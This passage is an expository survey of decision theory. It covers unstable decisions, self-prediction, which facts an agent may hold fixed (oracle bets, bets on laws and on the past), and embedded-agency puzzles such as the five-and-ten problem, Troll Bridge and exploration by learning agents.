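Frank Arntzenius builds equilibrium into his theory more directly, by requiring a rational person to be in equilibrium when she decides. In *No Regrets* (2007), he holds that she should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. He interprets her confidence in each option as a mixed decision, such as a decision to go to Aleppo with a probability of 50%.

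Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that Arntzenius miscalculates the value of mixed decisions, and illustrates the mistake with a bet. An animal shelter is sending you two brothers, Tom and Tim, who are equally likely to be cats or dogs. You agree to bet $100 that Tim is a dog if Tom turns out to be a cat, and that Tim is a cat if Tom turns out to be a dog. Either bet on Tim would be fair by itself, but you are certain to lose because the brothers are the same species.

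The man in Damascus would make a similar mistake if he thought a mixed decision gave him a 50% chance of surviving. If the book is 90% reliable about where he ends up, his chance is only 10%. Tossing a coin would raise the man's chance to 50%, wherever it sent him, if Death could not foresee how it would land. But it would not settle Paul's problem. If the toss gave him no evidence about whether he is a psychopath, a 50% chance of pressing would be worth half of 4.5, so pressing outright would still look better.

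### Is instability harmless?

In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019), Armendt thinks causal decision theory needs no extra rules. An agent should value her options using her current beliefs and revise those valuations if her beliefs change as she deliberates. Each valuation is right when she makes it. In his view, Egan's mistake is to take advice that was right for an agent's initial beliefs and apply it after they have changed. Timothy Luke Williamson, in *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019), also denies that the button case refutes the theory.

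Armendt doesn't require an agent to reach equilibrium. Deliberation takes time, and the agent may have to stop early because she is tired or has other things to do. She should then choose whatever looks best at that moment. If she can see that more deliberation would end in a tie, she can skip it and just pick an option.

This advice is sensible in Damascus but much less comfortable in Paul's case, because if he picks pressing, he will think he is very likely to die. Armendt accepts that an agent may foresee regretting her choice, and points out that in unstable cases she would regret any simple choice. He also suspects that people who condemn pressing have followed the deliberation for only one step. After one more step, they would think that Paul probably isn't a psychopath and should press after all.

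That doesn't fully explain why people find pressing so much worse. If Paul presses, he should expect to be 94.5 worse off than if he hadn't, but if he doesn't press, he should expect to be only 4.5 worse off than if he had. Someone who compares these shortfalls can advise him not to press, even though neither option is ratifiable. David James Barnett's idea that ratifiability comes in degrees is similar. In Damascus the shortfalls are equal, so the comparison favors neither city.

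### Stability and the sure-thing principle

Another advantage of comparing shortfalls is that Paul can do it without knowing how likely he is to press. Gallow calls a decision theory stable if an agent can use it to rank her options knowing only the value of each option in each possible state of the world and the probability of each state given each option. Evidential decision theory is stable, but orthodox causal decision theory isn't. Gallow finds this troubling because an agent who follows the orthodox theory can lose permission to do something by deciding to do it. He doubts that such a permission is genuine.

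He proves that stability conflicts with Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, an agent can ignore a possibility if her choice has no effect on whether it comes about and her options would be equally good if it did. Suppose you are considering a bet that pays out tomorrow, and the world might end tonight whatever you do. If it ends, it won't matter whether you took the bet, so you can choose as if the world will survive.

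A variation on Paul's case shows how the conflict arises. Suppose an engineer has perfectly predicted whether Paul will press the button. If she predicted that he would, there is a 20 in 21 chance that she disconnected it, so pressing it does nothing. If she predicted that he wouldn't, she left it connected. Given that he presses, pressing is now worth −94.5/21 = −4.5. Given that he doesn't, pressing would still have been worth 4.5. Each option therefore has a shortfall of 4.5, so someone who compares shortfalls should rate them equally.

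But if the engineer disconnected the button, it makes no difference whether Paul presses it. By the sure-thing principle he can ignore that possibility, which leaves the original case, so the options should tie there too. Anyone who says he should leave the original button alone because pressing has a much larger shortfall has to give up the principle.

Evidential decision theorists have to give up the sure-thing principle for a different reason. Suppose the seminary and the army would suit Sophie equally well if she has the genetic condition, and equally well if she doesn't. By that principle, she should be indifferent between them. But an evidential decision theorist in her position would join the army, because choosing the seminary is a sign of the condition.

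Gallow proves that no stable theory satisfies the sure-thing principle together with two modest assumptions. The first is that it is irrational to choose an option whose best possible outcome is worse than the worst possible outcome of every alternative. The second is that someone who doesn't mind risk should treat a 50% chance of $100 just like a certain $50. He also proves a version for a weaker sure-thing principle, which covers only possibilities in which the options have the same outcome. For this he needs to assume that, before choosing, an agent can delete options that the first assumption rules out.

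Giving up the principle makes decisions harder, because an agent can no longer set aside every case in which her choice makes no difference. But giving it up may not be as bad as it sounds. The engineer makes pressing much less dangerous in one sense, since the chance that Paul will die if he presses falls from 95% to about 4.5%, and it isn't obviously irrational for Paul to take that into account. A causal decision theorist will reply that the engineer has already either disconnected the button or left it alone, so Paul should consider only what pressing would do in each case.

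### Can an agent predict its own choice?

The man in Damascus changes his mind because he keeps changing his estimate of how likely he is to go to Aleppo. Some philosophers think he shouldn't use such an estimate while he is deliberating. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends a weak and a strong version of this view. On the weak version, someone choosing between options must regard each as a serious possibility, and on the strong version, she should not assign probabilities to them.

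Levi's main argument is about bets. Suppose a diner prefers red wine to white, and someone offers her a ticket that pays $1 if she orders red. She can guarantee a win by ordering red, so she should be willing to pay any price up to $1. If her probability for an event is the most she would pay for a $1 ticket on it, she must be certain that she will order red. But then white isn't a serious possibility, so on the weak version she has only one option. The rules of rational choice would then never rule out an option she had. Levi concludes that she should not assign probabilities to what she will order.

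Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, replies that the diner might be willing to buy the ticket and order red wine without being willing to buy the ticket considered by itself. Similarly, a driver behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he shouldn't accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Levi answers that the diner chooses the ticket and the wine together, so she has no room for doubt.

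Even if Levi is right about that, the price she would pay may be a bad measure of her confidence, because the offer gives her a new reason to order red. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, imagines a bet that pays him a million dollars if he falls asleep tonight. He is normally very confident he will, but if he had made that bet, he would expect to lie awake worrying about it. Hájek also points out that the diner could be certain she will choose the best wine without yet having worked out which one it is.

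Levi allows that a deliberating agent could have probabilities for her options, but he thinks they would be useless to her. Rabinowicz thinks they could help her decide which options are worth her time, and that they explain why people go back and forth in cases like Damascus. Hájek adds that causal decision theorists need these probabilities whenever an agent's choice is evidence about how the world is arranged. The man's estimate of a 26% chance that the book says Aleppo depended on his being 20% confident that he would go there. Vavova replies that Hájek has overlooked the best version of the view he attacks, and that there is a real puzzle about how deliberation and prediction fit together.

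Levi accepts that his view conflicts with causal decision theory and counts this against the theory. He thinks agents should value an option using only the probabilities of its consequences given that they take it. On this view, the man has a 10% chance of surviving in either city, and Paul values pressing at −94.5. Neither figure changes as they deliberate, so the instability disappears.

The strong version also restricts what the man can think about things other than his own choice. Suppose his brother, who knows him well, thinks there is a 26% chance that the book says Aleppo. If the man adopted that figure, he could work backwards and find that he was 20% likely to go there. To avoid assigning a probability to his own choice, he would need to have no opinion about how likely the book is to say Aleppo, even though Death filled it in weeks ago.

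## Which facts may an agent hold fixed when comparing options?

In an example from Frank Arntzenius, a gambler has to bet on every game between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees win 90% of these games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1.

| Bet | Yankees win (probability 0.9) | Red Sox win (probability 0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
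| Yankees | $1 | −$2 | $0.70 |
| Red Sox | −$1 | $2 | −$0.70 |

She should bet on the Yankees. But before each game, an oracle who is never wrong tells her whether she will win or lose her bet. If she hears that she will win, the Red Sox look better, because a winning bet on them pays $2 and a winning bet on the Yankees pays only $1. If she hears that she will lose, the Red Sox look better again, because a losing bet on them costs $1 instead of $2. An evidential decision theorist who reasons this way will bet on the Red Sox every time and lose an average of 70 cents a game, so she would do better not to hear the predictions.

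### Where the reasoning goes wrong

The oracle truthfully tells the gambler that she will win, but she mistakenly applies this to both bets. The two teams cannot both win the same game, so she can conclude only that she will win the bet she actually makes. If she bets on the Yankees, a bet on the Red Sox would have lost.

Chris Leong, in *Oracle predictions don't apply to non-existent worlds*, gives this answer to a version of the case that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes. An oracle's prediction has to be correct only about the world that actually comes about. What the oracle can truthfully say also depends on how the gambler would react to hearing it:

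| How she bets | What the oracle can say if the Yankees will win | What the oracle can say if the Red Sox will win |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the Yankees | "You will win" | "You will lose" |
| Always on the Red Sox | "You will lose" | "You will win" |
| Yankees after "win", Red Sox after "lose" | Either | Neither |
| Red Sox after "win", Yankees after "lose" | Neither | Either |

Before 90% of games, the oracle tells someone who always bets on the Yankees that she will win her bet. She might plan to switch to the Red Sox whenever she hears this, hoping to win $2 instead of $1. But then the oracle would have to stay silent before every game that the Yankees were going to win.

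A comment on Leong's post describes a case in which the losing argument would be sound. If someone promises to fix the game so that the bettor wins whichever bet she makes, "I will win" is true of both bets, and she should bet on the Red Sox. In another comment, an oracle says that a taxi will arrive in one minute. This helps someone decide whether to fetch her coat, because the taxi will come at the same time either way. Hearing that she will fetch her coat in time for the taxi would not help her.

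Vladimir Nesov suggested rewording Leong's principle so that a prediction has to hold only in the world where the oracle delivers it. This also covers predictions that the oracle never makes. Suppose that the oracle charges a large fee for each prediction and the gambler cannot refuse to pay. She may then want to react to predictions in ways that would make them false, so that the oracle cannot make them. By betting on the Red Sox if told she will win and on the Yankees if told she will lose, she would escape the fee in 90% of games. Nesov's wording still needs care, as noted in a further comment. If the oracle says that she will win, the prediction has to be true of the bet she then makes, but it need not be true of the other bet she could have made.

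The same discussion includes a proposal to stipulate that the prediction is correct under every option, since the gambler already considers making each bet even though she will make only one. But in the baseball case, this stipulation brings back the argument for betting on the Red Sox and the losses that result from following it.

Leong thinks the principle also undermines the causal argument for taking the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, since that argument holds the prediction fixed. This doesn't follow, because causal decision theorists hold fixed what the predictor predicted, but not that the prediction is correct. They can agree that the prediction would have been wrong if the agent had chosen differently.

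### Decisions with foreknowledge

In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow discusses agents who know something about the future because future events cause them to know it, perhaps through an oracle who can see what will happen. He thinks these agents should hold fixed whatever their choice does not causally influence.

In his simplest case, you can pay $50 for a bet that pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads. Normally this bet would be worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25. But an oracle tells you that the coin will land tails. Your bet doesn't affect the coin, so the coin would land tails whether or not you bet, and you should decline. If you still used the 50% chance, you would accept a bet you know you would lose.

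In a harder case, you have to flip one of two coins. The black coin lands heads two times in three, and the white coin lands tails two times in three. If you flip the black coin, you win $90 on heads and lose $90 on tails. If you flip the white coin, you win and lose nothing. The oracle says that the coin you flip will land tails. If you are going to flip the black coin, you will therefore lose $90. But if you are going to flip the white coin, the prediction is only about that coin, and flipping the black coin would still be worth ⅔ × $90 − ⅓ × $90 = $30 on average. You know that the coin you flip will land tails, but you don't know that it would land tails whichever coin you flipped. How good the black coin looks therefore depends on how likely you think you are to flip it, so this is another unstable decision.

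Reuben Stern proposes that agents should hold their foreknowledge fixed under every option. Gallow objects with an example in which you choose between $1 and $100, and an oracle tells you that in ten minutes you will be $100 richer. If you hold this fixed, you have to think that you would be $100 richer even if you took the $1, so you have no reason to prefer the $100. But the oracle's prediction is true only because you are going to take the $100. If the oracle instead says that you will take the $1, you still shouldn't take it, because you would know this only because you were going to choose badly, and you can still take the $100.

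Gallow's rule gives the gambler good advice too. Her bet doesn't influence which team wins, so she should hold that fixed, but it does influence whether she wins her bet. Suppose that, before the oracle spoke, she thought she was equally likely to bet on either team, regardless of which would win. There was then a 45% chance that she would bet on the Yankees and win, and a 5% chance that she would bet on the Red Sox and win. If she hears that she will win, she should therefore still be 90% confident in the Yankees, and a bet on them is still worth 70 cents. If she hears that she will lose, she should again start out 90% confident in the Yankees, but the more she leans towards betting on them, the less confident she should be that they will win.

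### Betting on the laws

Determinism makes it harder to hold fixed everything outside one's influence. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the laws and the complete state of the world at one time imply everything that happens at other times. Nobody's choice influences the laws or the distant past, but together they imply what each person will do. An agent who supposes that she does something else therefore has to let the laws or the past vary.

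Arif Ahmed used this to construct two bets against causal decision theory. McNamara discusses both in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*. For the first, let L be a deterministic theory of the laws of nature that you are almost certain is true. You can have either a bet that pays $1 if L is true or one that pays $1 if L is false. Your choice has no influence on whether L is true, so you should obviously bet on L.

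Combining the original formula for causal decision theory with Lewis's ranking of possible worlds gives a different result. In the closest world where you choose differently, the past is the same until shortly before your choice, when a small miracle changes your mind. L allows no exceptions, so it is false in that world. Suppose that L is true and you bet on it. You win $1, but if you had bet against L, a miracle would have made L false and you would also have won $1.

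Say you are 99% sure of L and think you are equally likely to make either bet. Assume also that if L is false, it would be false whichever bet you made.

| Possibility | Probability | Result of betting on L | Result of betting against L |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and you bet on it | 0.495 | Win | Win |
| L is true and you bet against it | 0.495 | Lose | Lose |
| L is false | 0.01 | Lose | Win |

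Betting on L is then worth 49.5 cents and betting against it is worth 50.5 cents. On this calculation, betting against L never comes out worse, however sure you are that L is true. The mistake here is failing to apply L to a bet that has no influence on it, whereas the gambler applied a prediction to a bet for which it did not hold.

Cian Dorr gives an example from outside decision theory of how strange Lewis's miracles are. Frank is a philosopher who has spent his career defending L, which is true. On Lewis's account, if someone had handed Frank a glass of water during a debate, there would have been a miracle, so L would have been false and Frank's whole career would have been a mistake.

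### Betting on the past

Ahmed's second bet is about P, a statement about the state of the world in the distant past. You are sure that if P is true, the laws lead from it to your keeping your arm down, and that if P is false, they lead to your raising it. You win or lose as follows:

| Option | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

Whether or not P is true, you get $9 more by raising your arm than by keeping it down. You can't influence the past, so a causal decision theorist who holds it fixed has to advise you to raise your arm. But if you raise it, P is false and you lose $1, whereas if you keep it down, P is true and you win $1. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment compares raising your arm to betting that you are not making that very bet.

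Dorr would hold the laws fixed and let the past differ very slightly all the way back. This gives the intuitive answer to both of Ahmed's bets, but Kment brings the problem back by changing the bet slightly. You now bet on whether the laws, combined with an exact description of the universe as it actually was yesterday, imply that you will keep your arm down. If the laws would be the same whatever you did, then whether they imply this would be the same too, and raising your arm looks $9 better again.

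Not everyone agrees that you should keep your arm down. Adam Elga points out that the argument for raising it is the same as the causal argument for taking the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. He thinks people who accept the argument there have some reason to accept it here too.

### Elga's dilemma

Elga also combined the two kinds of case into a dilemma, which Fusco (2023) tries to answer in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*. In the first problem, keeping your arm down counts as betting on L and raising it as betting against L. The second is a Newcomb problem in which you get $1 million if P is true, plus $1,000 if you raise your arm. A causal decision theorist wants to keep her arm down in the first problem and raise it in the second.

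Elga proved that she cannot always justify both betting on L and taking the extra $1,000 with a single set of beliefs about what each action would involve. He assumes that when she supposes an action, she rules out any combination of past and laws that implies the other action. Say she is 99% sure of L whichever action she supposes. If she supposes that she keeps her arm down, P must be at least 99% likely, so keeping it down is worth at least $990,000 in the Newcomb problem. If she supposes that she raises it, P can be at most 1% likely, so raising it is worth at most $11,000. The beliefs that lead her to bet on L would therefore make her give up the extra $1,000.

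Fusco replies that she can start with the same beliefs in both problems and still have different beliefs by the time she acts, because the prizes affect what she expects to do. Suppose you live in Hoboken, New Jersey, and are 75% confident that you will stay there tonight. A reliable predictor has left you $10 in Hoboken if she expected you to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to go there. Staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75, so you become more confident that you will stay, which makes staying look better still. In a separate problem, a predictor has put $20 in your bank account if she expected you to stay, and has left another $5 in Secaucus whatever she expected. You should go to Secaucus, since that gets you $5 more whatever she predicted. You can consistently stay in the first problem and go in the second.

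Similarly, an agent who is betting on L can become confident that she will keep her arm down, and therefore that P is true. In the Newcomb problem, she can become confident that she will raise it, and that P is false. If she faces both problems at once, combining the prizes creates a new problem, and causal decision theorists have no prior commitment about how to solve it unless the extra $1,000 exceeds the prize for betting correctly on L.

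This shows that Elga's proof doesn't establish that she is inconsistent, but she still has to decide what to hold fixed. When she is about to bet on L, she believes both L and P. If she then supposes that she raises her arm, she has to give up one of them. If she gives up L, betting against L looks like a sure win, so she has to keep L and let the past vary. In the Newcomb problem she has to hold the past fixed and let L vary, because if she kept L, she would think that keeping her arm down would have got her $1 million. Fusco deliberately leaves open whether the past or the laws would have been different, and so doesn't explain why the agent may switch.

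### Ignoring options that were never possible

Kment thinks an agent should never let the past or the laws vary between options. If she is certain of a fact and certain that her decision does not affect it, she should hold it fixed under every option. Some possible combinations of unaffected facts make an option impossible. She should ignore those combinations when she evaluates that option, because it has no value under them. In the bet on the past, this means evaluating raising your arm on the assumption that the past and the laws allow it. P is then false, so you would lose $1. By the same method, keeping your arm down would win you $1.

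To evaluate betting on L, you set aside the 49.5% chance that L is true and you are bound to bet against it. Assuming you could make either bet if L is false, the probability that L is true is then 0.495/0.505, so betting on L is worth about 98 cents. Betting against it is worth about 2 cents.

Kment's theory can recommend betting against something you think is likely. Suppose you will get $1 for saying something true, and can either assert L or deny it. You think it 60% likely that L is true and you are bound to deny it, 10% likely that L is true and you are bound to assert it, and 30% likely that L is false and you could do either. To evaluate asserting L, you set aside the first possibility, which leaves a 0.1/0.4 = 25% chance that L is true. To evaluate denying L, you set aside the second, which leaves a 0.3/0.9 = 33% chance that L is false. So on Kment's theory you should deny L, even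 though you are 70% confident that L is true. Kment finds this plausible on reflection, because most of your confidence in L comes from a possibility in which you could not have asserted it.

The theory's advice in Newcomb's problem also depends on how confident you are in determinism. Suppose you are 99% sure that the predictor is right, and 50% confident that you have the million. If you are certain that the past and the laws of nature imply your choice, refusing the $1,000 is worth $990,000 and taking it is worth $11,000. If you think they only make your choice 99.99% likely, refusing is worth $500,000 and taking it is worth $501,000. A very small change in what you believe about physics therefore changes these values a great deal. Kment replies that your confidence that you have the million, on the assumption that you are able to refuse, changes just as abruptly. But this won't reassure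 someone who doubts that agents should make that assumption.

Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Luke Williamson also ask agents to ignore something, in their case particular outcomes. On Kment's account of their theory, you should disregard any outcome that an option could lead to only if the laws were broken. Raising your arm could win you $10 only if P were true, but if P were true, the laws would have kept your arm down. Ignoring that outcome leaves a loss of $1 for raising your arm and a gain of $1 for keeping it down, so keeping it down is better, which is the intuitive result.

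It does not help with the bet on L, so they later suggested two additions. One is to allow impossible worlds, in which the past and the laws stay the same and you still choose differently. The other is to deny that the bet on L is a real decision. Kment objects that neither is enough in cases involving a coin toss. Suppose someone tossed a coin yesterday with a 60% chance of landing tails. If you raise your arm, you win $1 if either P is true or the coin landed heads. If you keep it down, you win $1 if P is true and the coin landed tails. Since P is true only if you keep your arm down, you have a 40% chance of winning if you raise it and a 60% chance if you don't. But you could win or lose with either option without breaking the laws, so there is no outcome to disregard. If you are initially 50% confident in P, then on Sandgren and Williamson's theory, raising your arm is worth 70 cents and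 keeping it down is worth 30 cents.

James Joyce defends raising your arm in a bet on the past. He argues that if deterministic laws hold, only one of your options is possible and you have no real decision to make, so you should deliberate as if they did not hold. Kment tests this idea with another bet, in which you are nearly certain that determinism is true. Betting on it wins you $1 million if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses you $1 million if it is true and wins you $1 if it is false. Joyce's reasoning apparently implies that you should bet against determinism to win the $1, which is a strong reason to reject it.

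### Changing the theory of counterfactuals

Gallow would keep causal decision theory and change the account of counterfactuals instead. On his account of causal counterfactuals, both the laws and the past would have been the same if you had chosen differently. Most people would say this about an ordinary choice, and it gives the right answer to the bet on L. But if the world is deterministic, no possible world has the same past, the same laws and a different choice, so the claims about the laws and the past can't both describe a single closest world. And if you hold P fixed because it is about the past, you will still think you should raise your arm.

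McNamara thinks that what an agent may hold fixed depends on context. The context usually raises a question about the background, such as whether the money is already in the account. The agent should hold the answer fixed if her choice does not influence it and each possible answer is compatible with all her options. In Newcomb's problem, she therefore takes the $1,000. In the bet on L, the question is whether L is true, so she bets on L.

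In the bet on the past, you should raise your arm if you hold fixed whether P is true, but keep it down if you hold L fixed. You can't hold both fixed, because together they would leave you with only one option. McNamara proposes holding neither fixed and considering every way the world might be for all you know. This gives the same result as evidential decision theory, so you should keep your arm down.

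This handles Ahmed's bets and the usual Newcomb problem, but the results depend heavily on which questions the context raises. One can ask whether L is true as easily in Elga's Newcomb problem as in the bet on the past. If that question counts, McNamara's agent should give up the extra $1,000. A causal decision theorist who wants her to take it needs a reason to exclude the question.

### What each view requires

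The views differ over what a fact must be like before an agent may rely on it for every option:

- For an evidential decision theorist, the fact must be equally probable given each option. The gambler's "I will win" passes this test once the oracle has spoken, which is why she loses money. L passes too, but P fails.
- On Lewis's ranking, the fact must be about the past, up to shortly before the choice. P passes, but L fails because of the miracles.
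- For Gallow, it is enough that the choice does not influence the fact. "I will win" fails, while L and P both pass, although the agent cannot combine them in a single possible world. Fusco accepts the same requirement without saying which of the two gives way.
- For Sandgren and Williamson, a fact about the past counts only towards outcomes that the option could have without breaking the laws.
- Kment requires that the choice does not affect the fact, and that the agent is still confident of it after setting aside every possibility in which she could not take the option. L usually passes and P fails.
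- McNamara requires that the choice does not influence the fact, that the fact leaves every option possible, and that it answers a question the context raises, with no competing question.

None of these views lets an agent hold a fact fixed merely because it is true, since what the oracle tells the gambler is always true. All of them let the walker assume the same chance of rain with or without her umbrella, as long as her choice is not a sign of the weather. The causal views have the advantage in the baseball bet, where anyone can check the losses by counting games. It is much less clear which of them is right about P, because no one could observe a different choice with the same past and the same laws.

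## Can predictions about untaken options be trusted if they are never tested?

After a baseball game, the gambler knows how either bet would have turned out, because the final score settles both. People usually learn less about the options they didn't take. Suppose a woman eats lunch at the same café every day and rates its food 6 out of 10. She once tried the café next door, on a day when the cook was away, and rated it 3. She would usually rate its food 7, but she doesn't learn this because she never goes back.

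If she had gone on an unusually good day and rated the food 9, she would have kept going back, and her rating would soon have come down to 7. Someone who overestimates an option takes it and discovers the mistake, while someone who underestimates it avoids it and stays mistaken. Retraining a planner on its own failures can therefore help correct its overestimates.

### The five-and-ten problem

A mistaken belief that an option is bad can even make itself true, at least in the sense used in logic textbooks. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a computer program that must take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and is designed to get as much money as possible. The program knows its own code and the code of its environment, which pays out whichever bill the program takes.

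The program first searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. If the program searches for long enough, it always takes the five, even though the ten is worth more.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a system of logic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true," then it can prove P. Let P be the statement "If I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get nothing."

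1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. The program will find it and, since $5 is more than nothing, take the five.
3. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It does not take the ten, so the second half of P has a false if-clause. By the textbook rule, that makes the second half true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. The program's own logic can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it can therefore prove P.

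The program finds the proof and takes the five. It has made no logical error, but "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true only in the sense that Zack's and Jack's predictions are both true if Pete folds, and that is no reason to turn down $10. Bonanno showed that material conditionals are good enough for an agent who thinks she might take any of her options, but this program can prove that it won't take the ten.

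Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by having the program take the five in response to a proof and the ten by default. A program that acted on the first proof it found about the value of both bills would take the ten, because there is a very short proof that each bill is worth its face value. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly get longer as the world becomes harder to predict, whereas sensible proofs do.

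Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't solve the problem. If the program is certain that it will take the five, its probability of taking the ten is 0, so the probability of any outcome given that it takes the ten is 0/0, which is undefined. If the program is slightly uncertain, that probability is defined but may still not be sensible. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that will take its best option only if cosmic rays have damaged it. When the agent supposes that it takes that option, it concludes that it must be damaged and should pay a large sum to be reset. If the best option is worth 10, the other is worth 5 and a reset costs 8, the best option looks worth only 2, less than the other option.

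That figure may be accurate as a conditional expectation, since only damaged agents take the best option. But undamaged agents avoid the option only because they judge it by that expectation. A causal decision theorist would hold fixed that the agent is undamaged and value the option at 10.

People also make absurd predictions about untaken options, usually without harm. Someone about to take the $10 might think she would have to be blind to take the $5. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, she still sees that taking the $5 would be worse, so she makes the right choice. An absurd prediction is harmful when it makes the better option look worse.

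### Troll Bridge

One way to block the spurious proof is the "chicken rule", under which a program immediately takes any option it proves it won't take. A program that follows this rule can't prove in advance what it will do, unless its logic is inconsistent.

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, describes a case where the chicken rule causes a new problem. A program can cross a river by bridge, which is worth 10, or wade, which is worth 0. If it crosses the bridge for a dumb reason, a troll will blow up the bridge, and that outcome is worth −10. In one version, the only dumb reason is that the program gave crossing the bridge a probability of 0, so the chicken rule made it cross. When the rule doesn't apply, the program takes whichever option has the higher expected utility, and it assigns probability 1 to anything it can prove.

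Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion. The program then assigns −10 to crossing and 0 to wading, so only the chicken rule could make it cross. But the troll would blow up the bridge if the program crossed for that reason. So if there is a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to one. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, so the program always wades.

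It would wade even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a point, because it is certain of the explosion and so sees no chance of gaining the 10 points. Yet if it had crossed just because it expected to gain 10, the troll would not have blown up the bridge. Experience doesn't necessarily help either. A program that learns gradually, both from its results and from new proofs, might cross safely many times, gaining 10 points each time, and then find the proof and stop crossing.

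Demski compares the program to an evidential decision theorist in a case like Sophie's, because the program treats crossing as a sign of a fault in its own logic. One reader thought the program's reasoning was sane, because a program that crosses must have proved that crossing is safe, and only an inconsistent program could prove that. A reply in the same discussion gives the example of a chess player, who has to work out what a move would lead to without assuming that she would be mad to make it. Otherwise she might avoid a good move because it looks mad, even though it looks mad only because she avoids it.

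### Should counterfactual and conditional expectations agree?

Demski argues in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that what an agent expects would happen if she took an option should equal what she expects to happen given that she takes it. Otherwise, a bookmaker can offer her a Dutch book, a series of bets that she would accept and that together guarantee her a loss.

Suppose a predictor who is right 90% of the time has put $100 in whichever of two boxes she expected you to leave closed. You are 50% confident that you will open the left one. Before you choose, a bookmaker offers you a bet for $1. If you open the left box, you win $5 if it is empty and lose $5 if it contains the money. If you open the right box, the bet is off. There is a 50% chance that the bet will count, and a 90% chance that the left box is empty given that you open it. The bet is worth 0.5 × (0.9 × $5 − 0.1 × $5)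 = $2, so you buy it.

Now you have to choose a box. If you are a causal decision theorist, you think there is a 50% chance that the left box is empty, whichever box you open. On that view, the bet would be worth nothing if you opened the left box, and it would be off if you opened the right one. When the bookmaker offers you 50 cents to cancel the bet, you accept, and you have then lost 50 cents whichever box you open.

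Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, make a related argument with two scenarios. In one, a causal decision theorist makes a single choice that loses her money on average, and in the other, a sequence of choices guarantees her a loss. She could reply to the bookmaker that she shouldn't buy a bet she can foresee cancelling. Demski's argument also fails when an agent is certain that she won't take an option, because a bet that counts only if she takes it is then worth nothing to her. The argument therefore can't correct predictions about the options that an agent is least likely to test.

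Demski thinks the counterfactual and conditional expectations should be equal, but suggests not deriving the first from the second, because doing so causes the program's mistake at the bridge. Suppose instead that the program starts with a counterfactual expectation of 10 for crossing, and that a proof that crossing is bad would not automatically change this expectation. Even with such a proof, the program might still cross because it expected to gain 10, and the troll would let it. The argument that crossing leads to an explosion then fails, so the program never finds the proof and both expectations stay at 10. Demski has not yet worked out a full theory that keeps the expectations equal in this way.

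Such a theory would need a way to constrain beliefs about untaken options. In a small Newcomb problem, an agent can take or refuse $1, and it gets another $10 only if a perfect predictor had predicted that it would refuse. The agent believes in causal decision theory but sometimes refuses as an experiment. When it refuses, it gets $10 and concludes that taking the $1 would have given it $11. When it takes the $1, it gets only that and concludes that refusing would have given it nothing. No result will contradict these beliefs. Demski thinks the agent is failing to learn, while a causal decision theorist would say that both conclusions are right.

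### Trying options at random

A simple way to test predictions about untaken options is to take those options occasionally. Suppose the program in the five-and-ten problem picks a bill at random in 2% of rounds. It will then take the ten in at least 1% of rounds and learn that doing so yields $10. After that it will normally take the ten, and the random picks will cost an average of only 5 cents a round.

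Demski and Garrabrant say that experimenting works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to do so. Otherwise it could treat its experiments as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

Experiments can do much more harm when one of the options is disastrous. An experimenting agent with a button that destroys the world would eventually press it. If it had a 0.1% chance of pressing it each day, the world would have only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 days. *Asymptotically optimal* agents eventually do as well as possible in every environment they might be in. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that, under certain assumptions, such agents have to keep trying everything, so every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes impossible for the agent to cause. If the event is the agent's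 own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or incapacitated.

Random experiments can also give misleading results. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. If he steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee it, and the applicant may profit from the theft. But if he would steal regularly, the interviewer will notice and not hire him. The results of his random thefts are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if he made a habit of it.

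*Troll Bridge* includes a simpler agent that learns only from rewards and never looks for proofs. Suppose the troll blows up the bridge only when this agent crosses as an experiment. If the agent starts out optimistic, it keeps crossing on purpose and gains 10 points each time. If it starts out pessimistic, it crosses only as an experiment, and the bridge blows up every time. It gathers excellent evidence that crossing is bad, even though it would gain 10 points if it crossed on purpose.

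Demski would rather have agents experiment only when they expect to gain more from the information than they lose by experimenting. Suppose the woman with the café has 200 lunches left this year. She expects another meal next door to be 3 points worse than her usual one, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the food there is 1 point better. She also thinks she could find out with one more visit. Going back would lose her about 3 points and gain her an average of about 0.1 × 199 ≈ 20 points over the remaining lunches, so she should go. With only 20 lunches left, she shouldn't go, because she would gain only about 2 points on average.

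If she thought the food had nearly killed her, she might reasonably never go back, and then she would never find out if she was wrong. Demski hopes to prove that an agent that experiments in this way will learn everything it needs to, except about options it considers too risky to try.

### Judging only the predictions that are tested

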